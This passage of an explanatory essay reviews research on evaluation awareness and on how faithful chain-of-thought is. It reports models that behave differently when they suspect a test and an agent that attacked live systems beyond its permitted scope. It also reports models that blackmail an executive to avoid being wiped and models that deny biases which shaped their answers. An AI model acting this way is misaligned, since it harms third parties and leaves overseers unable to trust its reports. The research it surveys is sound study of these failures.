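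Heidari and colleagues then steered four of the models, meaning they added the direction to each model's activity while it wrote. Pushing towards the evaluation side raised the average rating by about 0.2 for one model, 0.7 for another and 1.5 for a third. The fourth responded irregularly and sometimes returned nothing. Pushing the other way didn't consistently lower the ratings, which were already close to zero.

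The steering results suggest that the direction affects what the models say, rather than being a by-product like the reading on the car's thermometer. But steering may have made the models think about evaluation in general without making them take the current conversation to be an evaluation, just as reminding people of rain can make them mention it on a dry day. The researchers also measured only whether the models talked about being tested. In the records job, this would be like finding that the supposed belief affects the closing report without finding out whether it affects the check.

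### Tests and things that look like tests

Researchers often train probes for evaluation awareness on benchmark questions and ordinary chats. These differ in form as well as purpose, since many benchmarks set multiple-choice questions in a fixed layout. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated form from purpose in experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, comparing a standard probe with one trained on test prompts and user prompts, each in both forms. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

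| Prompt | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question in its usual layout | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational text from a test dataset | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary user's question | 0% | 0% |
| User's question rewritten in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was evidently responding to layout. Length can't explain its mistakes, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and chats used to train it. A formal tone can't explain them either, because rewriting users' questions in academic language without changing their layout had almost no effect.

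With a 94.5% error rate, the probe is terrible at detecting whether a prompt came from a test. But we want it to detect what the model takes the prompt to be, and a model could reasonably mistake a user's question for an exam question if it came with four lettered options. We can't determine from a prompt's origin whether the model made that mistake. The second probe's success is also inconclusive, because Devbunova trained and tested it on prompts from the same four sources, and it may have learned to recognise those sources.

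The model could therefore be using layout as evidence that it is in a test, or layout could affect its answers directly, without any such belief. Devbunova didn't measure how the model behaved, so her results don't show which is true. They do show that a high score on benchmarks and chats alone is weak evidence of a belief about tests. Heidari and colleagues avoided part of the problem by building their direction from pairs with the same content and style, though the prompts they tried it on still differed in topic, style and length.

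### A model that marks what it takes for a test

If a model recognises a test without mentioning it, researchers have nothing to check a probe against. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked after an interaction, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 brought up the subject unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

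Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report these figures and offer a way around the problem. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign, §, in its answer when it takes itself to be under evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. A "model organism" is a model that researchers train to have a property they want to study, much as biologists breed mice with a particular disease.

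The sign appeared at very different rates on different material. Donnelly and colleagues then changed what the model's instructions said about testing, or steered the model's activity without changing the text. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the sign on a multiple-choice knowledge test (MMLU), a set of harmful requests used in safety testing (HarmBench) and real users' messages (WildChat).

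| Condition | MMLU | HarmBench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement about testing | 99.7 | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| Told that this is an evaluation | 99.9 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Told that this is not an evaluation | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Activity steered towards evaluation | 99.9 | 40.8 | 37.5 |
| Activity steered towards ordinary use | 90.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The MMLU column shows that layout alone doesn't produce the sign in this model, because the sign almost disappeared when the instructions denied that this was an evaluation, even though the questions were still multiple choice. The model could instead be reacting to the statement in its instructions without believing it. This is more plausible because telling the model that it was in deployment, meaning ordinary use, lowered the MMLU figure only to 98.3%. Donnelly and colleagues reply that a model in deployment can still be evaluated, so the model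 could accept the statement and still believe it was being evaluated. The last two rows are more useful here, because steering changed how often the sign appeared while the text stayed the same, although its effect on MMLU was small.

We also need an independent reason to think that the sign marks a belief, or we would be inferring the belief from the sign and then using the belief to explain the sign. Donnelly and colleagues compared when the new model printed the sign with what the original model, before this training, wrote about the same prompts. The new model was more likely to print the sign where the original model had written that something looked like a test question, with a rank correlation of 0.42. It was slightly less likely to do so (−0.09) where the original model had inferred an evaluation from the intent of a request, which happened mostly in safety tests. "It believes it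 is in a test" covers both kinds of recognition, but the sign is more likely only with the first. The records job looks nothing like an exam question, so a model that took it for a test would have to be responding to other cues.

The sign was also nearly absent from tasks in which the model used tools, the kind most like the records job. Even when the instructions announced an evaluation, it appeared in only 6.3% of answers on one set of harmful tasks and 0.4% on another. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to how much those tasks differed from the material they used in training. If they are right, the sign's absence is not evidence of what the model took such tasks to be.

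### Whether recognising a test changes conduct

People who suspect that a model is behaving well for its examiners worry about more important behaviour than printing a symbol or talking about tests. Donnelly and colleagues review several studies of such behaviour, and the findings disagree. In 2025 Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem steered models' awareness of tests and found that safety-related behaviour shifted, but by different amounts and in different directions in different models. Bronson Schoen and colleagues changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing reasoning about evaluation. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026), however, Amelie Knecht, Lucas Florin and Thilo Hagendorff report that adding or removing remarks about evaluation in the reasoning of open models had at most small effects on their answers.

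That title goes further than the experiment supports, as Donnelly and colleagues describe it. Deleting a model's remark about being tested may leave the belief in place, since the two versions of Claude show that a model can recognise far more tests than it mentions. The model's answer may then stay the same even though the belief affects it. The result is still evidence against explaining these models' answers by what they wrote about being tested.

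Steering also had opposite effects in different models. We should expect this if the models' wishes differ, but an observer who chose which wish to attribute after seeing the result could explain an effect in either direction. So these studies don't support the general claim that models follow rules because they think they are being tested. The observer in the records job would need steering results for that particular model, doing work with tools, with the check as the measured outcome.

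### Anthropic's test of its own explanation

Anthropic did something close to this to check its July explanation that its models mistook their real targets for part of a simulation. The explanation had some support besides the attacks, since Anthropic had told the models this in its prompts. For the September assessment, researchers went back to chosen points in the record, edited the evidence in front of the model, and ran the model from there many times.

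Researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to uploading a malicious package to a public registry. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the proportion of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the proportion in which it went on to act outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. At an earlier point, too, roughly 74 to 89% of reruns went ahead whether the added evidence suggested a real internet or a fake one.

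The model completely stopped uploading the package by its original route only when a line in the results bluntly described the host as live on the public internet and not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

These results suggest that the model held back only when it was nearly certain that its target was real. If it attacks unless it is at least 95% sure, then raising its confidence from 5% to 50% would change what it writes about the target but not whether it attacks. On this reading, the model didn't need to believe that the registry was simulated in order to attack it, because serious uncertainty would have been enough. Anthropic's July explanation suggested that the model would have stopped if it had doubted the simulation. The reruns count against that and fit Anthropic's later description of the model as reckless.

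The model's actions may also have partly caused the belief. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. But in the original run, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. Researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect anything real. Shortly after it committed to the upload, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. About 180 actions later, the figure had dropped to about 15%. If the model became confident only after making the decision, its confidence can't explain the decision, though it might help explain why the model kept going for so long.

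These answers are imperfect evidence of what the model believed, because it admitted possible harm 27% of the time when researchers described the question as a private note and 13% of the time otherwise.

Anthropic suspects that momentum also played a part. It inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, without saying whether anything was real. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. If momentum did play a part, the model's beliefs about the internet don't fully explain its behaviour.

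The same method gave different results for the other two models that Anthropic examined in depth. An unreleased research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. When researchers reran it from that point, it stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time, and never when they replaced the name with an invented one. When they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the situation was real, it always stopped. It stopped 14% of the time after a neutral sentence, and never after a sentence saying that the internet was simulated. The supposed belief therefore seems to affect the behaviour here, as the explanation requires. The inserted sentences may have influenced the next words directly, but replacing the name added no statement about simulations.

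Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It wrote that the company was real, so a belief in a simulation couldn't explain its conduct. Further evidence that the company was real made little difference. The model acted against the company's system in 69% of unedited reruns and 67% of reruns with the added evidence. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. Apparently, the attack depended on the model's belief that it had permission. But the notice and the note were also instructions, so the model may have obeyed them without first revising a belief about permission. Even so, the experiment distinguished between two explanations that fitted the original attack equally well.

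All these reruns began partway through, with a record of the model's earlier attacks in the context window. Anthropic therefore also built simulated exercises that ran from the start. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and in every such run it had described the systems or the people involved as fake. We would expect this if the model was willing to do harm because it believed they were fake, but also if it had already decided to do harm and then found an excuse. The belief was also true, since the exercises were simulated.

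### Turning internal activity into text

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 privately doubted what it wrote by using a natural language autoencoder, a tool that produces a paragraph describing what a model's activity at one point represents. The model explicitly called its environment simulated in the text accompanying 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's description referred to something as real when the nearby text didn't. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the tool described a real one.

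This seems to offer a way to identify a belief independently of what the model says and does, though the tool sometimes makes things up and its descriptions can be ambiguous. In some descriptions, the model was "building a justification for continuing", which may show that the model was rationalising. As Anthropic points out, the model was then writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the tool may only have been describing the text. A second tool, which compares the model's activity with the activity that usually comes before a given word, found signs of words such as "perhaps" slightly more often when the model called its surroundings simulated than in comparable passages (11.6% against 8.2%). Anthropic treats both findings as weak evidence.

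Donnelly and colleagues could test such tools more directly, because their model's section sign gave them something to predict. They used an activation oracle, a copy of the original model trained to answer questions about activity that researchers feed into it. They gave it activity from before the sign appeared and asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. On the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best version of the oracle reached a median of 0.63 across four sets of prompts. The same model without the special training reached 0.58. The best of ten probes reached 0.66, and the best of 22 readings from a method that translates activity into likely words reached 0.72. These figures somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers picked each winner after seeing the results.

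In one of the four sets, the prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the sign with a score of 0.97. A tool could therefore score very well on this set by detecting the first word, without detecting any belief. Poor scores are ambiguous too, because a tool that correctly detected what the model took a prompt to be would still score badly if the sign were an unreliable indicator of it.

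More accurate descriptions would help identify beliefs, but they wouldn't show that the model uses them. Anthropic's reruns changed the text Mythos 5 read, while its autoencoder only described the model's internal activity. To test whether that activity affects behaviour, researchers would have to change it at the points where the autoencoder reported something real, keep the text the same, and see whether the model still went ahead with the upload.

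## Whether a model's written reasoning gives its reasons

Suppose the model in the records job wrote "this may be a test, so I should leave the check on" and then left it on. An observer who quotes this sentence seems to have avoided a circular explanation, because the model wrote it before acting and gave the belief as its reason.

But the sentence is also an output that needs explaining, and the reason it states may not have affected what the model did, like one of the poisoner's reasons in Davidson's example.

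A model can write a reasoning step before its answer even though it derived the step from that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Its written steps led to 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would give 4.

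We can ask three separate things about the model's reasoning in the records job:

- Does the text influence the answer? If the model had written something else, would it have been more likely to switch the check off?
- Does the text mention what influenced the answer? If an odd company name made the difference, does the name come up?
- Does the stated reason do the influencing? If the model had written everything except the remark about a test, would it still have left the check on?

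Removing a whole passage of a model's reasoning can have a different effect from removing a single remark in it. Suppose the model wrote that this might be a test and also copied out the rule against switching off the check. Removing the whole passage might change what the model did, even if removing only the remark about a test would not.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Most of the evidence on what models leave out of their reasoning comes from planting a hint in a question. In 2023 Miles Turpin and others gave models similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, such as a suggested answer. The feature changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention it in their reasoning. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this is roughly like holding the reasoning constant while the answer changes, so the question must affect the answer by some route other than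 the stated reasoning.

"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (Anthropic, 2025) tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each hint pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all models, it was 79.4% for hints that supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but 35.5% for hints stating that the model had given that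 answer before.

These rates depend heavily on the method, so we can't give one figure for how often models mention what influenced them. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient or the model had changed. Judging the same responses a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. Still, every model left out some hints.

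Final answers are even less informative than the written reasoning. A keyword search found references to the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 93% and zero. Someone who reads only the closing report from the records job could therefore miss an influence that the model wrote about at length in its reasoning.

### Reasoning that carries a hint without naming it

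Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be accurate about what it includes, since any short text has to omit most of a model's computation. To test this, they generated many answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several answers influenced by the hint would mention it. With 16 answers and a hint from a professor, the chance was about 0.9 for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but below 0.5 for two others. Extra answers barely raised the chance when the hint was in metadata or in black squares marking an answer.

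The result for Gemma is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model mentioned the hint in 13% of its answers to each question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 answers would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. Also, a model's mention of an influence in one run doesn't help explain its answer in a different run.

Their other argument is stronger. A hint can affect the answer through the reasoning even if the model never names it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this by moving reasoning from one prompt to another:

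1. They gave a model a question with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and chose a response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.
2. They cut the reasoning off after a certain sentence and placed what was left after the same question, now without the hint.
3. They had the model continue from there 100 times and counted how often it gave the hinted answer.
4. They repeated this for each sentence in the reasoning.

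Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written with a hint and transplanted it into a prompt without the hint. Across 40 questions, the model gave the hinted answer more often as they transplanted more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. Since the hint was no longer in the prompt, its influence must have come through the text. They call this "nudged reasoning". A hint affects which facts the model recalls and whether it reconsiders. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

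A model's stated reasons can be real ones. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for their names. In the model's reasoning, sentences calling a candidate overqualified were among those that pushed it most strongly towards "no". Differences in the kinds of sentences it wrote accounted, on average, for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between candidates with stereotypically Black female and White male names, though this mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The model may reject a candidate because it judges them overqualified, and judge them overqualified partly because of their name. Citing only the judgement would then correctly explain the rejection, but leave out why the model made the judgement.

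### Sentences about self-preservation

Macar and colleagues also studied a scenario in which a model reads a company's emails. The model learns that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models write things such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" and then blackmail him. This reasoning suggests that they blackmail Kyle because they want to survive.

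The researchers took 20 blackmail responses from each of four models. At each sentence of the reasoning, they had the model write 100 new continuations, and compared the outcomes when it wrote something different with those when the original sentence remained. Models often return to an idea later, so the researchers kept resampling until nothing similar to the original sentence appeared in the rest of the text.

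Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to eliminate, taking about one to four rounds, and their absence made almost no difference to what the model did. The researchers measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of each outcome without the sentence, p, and with it, q:

D = Σ p log(p/q)

The divergence was between 0.001 and 0.003. If there were only two outcomes, each with a 50% chance when the sentence was present, a divergence of 0.003 would mean that removing the sentence changed that chance to about 54% or 46%. Sentences in which the model formed a plan, such as emailing Kyle about the affair, had larger effects.

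Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't regard it as definitive. Removing a sentence may leave the corresponding internal state in place. Threatening Kyle to stop the wipe also makes most sense if the model wants to stop it, so the sentences about the plan could still reflect such a wish. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against explaining the blackmail by what the models wrote about survival than against explaining it by a wish to survive.

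They also found that the effect of a replacement sentence depends on where it comes from. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had almost no effect. Sentences with similar meanings that the model generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Researchers who insert their own sentence and see no change may wrongly conclude that the model's reasoning doesn't affect its behaviour.

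### Estimates that drift towards a good cause

Recent models often ignore planted hints, so tests that use them are now less informative. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) instead looked for cases in which a model's own values influence its answers. In their main task, a model estimates a quantity that is hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentions a bet with a friend, under which they will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. In half the prompts, the causes are swapped. The threshold is the model's median estimate when the prompt doesn't mention a bet.

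A model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. If p is the proportion of estimates that actually do so, the bias is

2(p − 0.5)

Betley and colleagues collected 200 estimates from each model for each of nine questions. Roughly 90% of the estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured the good cause (a bias of about 0.8), compared with 58% of those from GPT-5.6 (a bias of 0.16).

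The models' written reasoning differed widely. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B openly aimed for a number that would help the good cause. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 needed an estimate below 40 million. It wrote that it should ignore the bet, then revised its estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, calling several of these numbers honest.

We can't tell from one run whether the bet affected the estimate, but we can work out a minimum number of false denials across many runs. Suppose 90 of 100 estimates are on the good side. Betley and colleagues would infer that the bet determined 80 of the estimates and that the other 20 split evenly between the two sides. If the model denied any influence in 85 of the 90 good-side runs, at most 10 of those denials could be true, so at least 75 must be false. By this method, false denials accounted for a large share of the bias in Claude models.

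For most of the proprietary models, the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning. When they compared summaries with the full text for Claude Opus 4.8, some summaries included an acknowledgement that the threshold had influenced the estimate, but the full text never did. They suspect that the summaries sometimes added the connection. Someone who reads a summary of the records job might quote a reason the model never wrote.

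They found similar biases in other tasks:

| Task | What the researchers varied | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the chance that the "AI bubble" will burst | The company the user might invest in | Claude models gave lower estimates when it was Anthropic |
| Estimate the chance that language models will lead to human-level AI | The company tagged in a sceptical tweet | Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher estimates when it was Anthropic |
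| Cite research relevant to a job offer | Whether Anthropic was the current or the new employer | Claude Fable 5 cited a paper that helps the case for moving in 50% of answers if Anthropic made the offer, and 15% if the user already worked there |
| Choose the best of four answers | The model named as the author of each answer | Coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI preferred answers credited to stronger models and, less consistently, to their own company's models |
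| Pick one of two leisure activities at random | Which activities were on offer | GPT-5.5 tended to pick activities it had rated highly in other conversations (correlation 0.82) |

Models sometimes mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected their answers. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a clock as a source of random numbers, the correlation was still 0.53, because the model often read the time before deciding which numbers meant which activity. The correlation fell to 0.14 with a coin-flipping tool, for which heads naturally means the first option.

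The leisure task avoids the circularity described earlier, because the models had stated their preferences in separate conversations. In the giraffe task, Betley and colleagues inferred the models' moral values from the same bias that those values were meant to explain. They then tried other bets, and the bias was as strong or nearly as strong when the only consequence was whether the user and the friend had to run 200 metres naked. This suggests that the models favoured whichever outcome seemed nicer, and that "moral values" is too narrow a description.

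The denials need not be lies. Betley and colleagues suggest that a model may aim to be accurate but be unable to detect what is influencing it. Training may also have punished admissions of bias. The way the estimates changed shows how a model could have a defensible reason for each revision and still be biased about when to stop revising. Claude Opus 4.8 ended on the other side in 48% of the runs that started on the bad side, but in only about 8% of those that started on the good side. Most models also reasoned for longer after a first estimate on the bad side.

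### Whether the models suspected a test

Perhaps the models recognised the bet as a test and favoured the good cause to look good. The full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 clearly referred to a test in only 5.1% of runs, but models recognise more tests than they mention. Betley and colleagues therefore told several models, in a sentence added to the start of the prompt, that it was part of an evaluation "designed to test your behavior".

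Telling the models that they were in a test made almost all of them mention evaluation more often and reduced their bias. Claude Opus 4.7's bias almost disappeared, and Gemini 3.1 Pro began to favour the bad cause slightly. Betley and colleagues infer that hidden awareness of being tested is unlikely to explain the original bias, because telling the models something they already believed should have changed nothing.

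The inference also holds if the models only half suspected a test. The notice would then have made them more certain, which should have increased the bias if that belief caused it, but the bias shrank. Kimi and Qwen models often wrote about tests even when given no notice, and they were also somewhat less biased in the runs where they did so.

The explanation can still be defended in two ways. The models might first have suspected a test of their generosity, then taken the notice to mean a test of their honesty. Both are beliefs about being tested, but they would have had different effects, as the two kinds of cholesterol do. Or the notice might have worked like an instruction to be careful, whatever the models believed. Researchers could check the first possibility by telling models which quality the test measures, and the second by steering the models' internal activity without changing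 the text, as in the evaluation-awareness experiments described earlier.

Even so, the result is evidence against the simplest form of the belief explanation, which made a definite prediction. Anyone who wants to keep the explanation now has to say which kind of test the models' belief was about, and that claim makes further predictions.

### What people say about their reasons

People also misreport what influenced them. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% preferred the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with plausible theories about its causes, much as an onlooker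 would, rather than by observing their own thinking.

Later research partly supported them. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and others asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. But K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more accurately while working on a problem than when asked later why they did something. In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned the stockings example. Shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right, switching their preference to each new pair that seemed no worse. Position would then have affected their choice only through these comparisons, so they could have been right to say they chose on quality. The hint in Macar and colleagues' experiment seems to have worked in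 a similarly indirect way.

The shoppers may still have had reasons. Davidson's poisoner can be wrong about why he killed Charles only if there is some fact about which reason he acted on. Similarly, a model that gives a false account of its reasons may still have had some, and we can look for them in other ways.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) test a model's reasons by changing the prompt. Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, saying that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9 when it returned numbers from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. We might say that it took "max" to be the maximum. The effect of the renaming supports this without relying on the model's explanation, although the names could also have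 affected the answer more directly.

Karvonen and colleagues also found that tools for reading internal activity, including natural language autoencoders and activation oracles, did not help another model predict the effects of such changes any better than reading the conversation alone. The autoencoders' descriptions usually covered both the feature that mattered and the behaviour, but explicitly said that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

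### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

Written reasoning matters most when a model can't do the task without it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) took correct reasoning from a small model, Gemma 2 9B, put an error into one step and had the model continue from there. On school mathematics problems, the error led to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time, and the model usually continued as if the error weren't there. The error led to a wrong answer 22.3% of the time on a general knowledge test and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The kinds of error also differed between these tasks, but difficulty mattered far more. When Jia and Mu used only numerical errors, the rate on hard arithmetic was 64.5%, about 16 times the rate on the school problems.

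On easy questions, then, a model may write out steps that it barely uses. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports other researchers' finding that models can keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. But when a model follows an error planted in its reasoning, it is evidently relying on the text. Smolin and Wilder also found differences between passages of reasoning about the same case that are consistent with such reliance, though they didn't alter the passages.

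METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tests whether models show their reasoning when they need it to reach an answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave three models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues had to be worked out, such as a sum hidden in a note about a software change. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown the main steps in working it out. To get enough data, METR had to use an unnatural prompt that made the models rely on the clues.

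A model can write out its steps without disclosing where they came from. METR gives the example of a model that correctly works out a clue but writes that it saw the numbers in a dream. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, even when the clues were hard. But another model, given only the problem, the reasoning and the answer, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that didn't.

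In the records job, the model probably has to plan its repairs in writing, so that part of its reasoning is likely to affect what it does. Noticing an odd company name and leaving the check on takes much less work, and the model could do both without mentioning a test. If it does mention one, the remark may not have influenced its decision.

To find out whether the remark in run 41 affected what the model did, we could restart the run just before the remark and let the model continue many times. If it left the check on equally often whether or not it wrote about a test, then the remark didn't keep the check on, though an unwritten belief still could have. Repeating the runs with an ordinary company name would show whether the name mattered, even if the model had never mentioned it.
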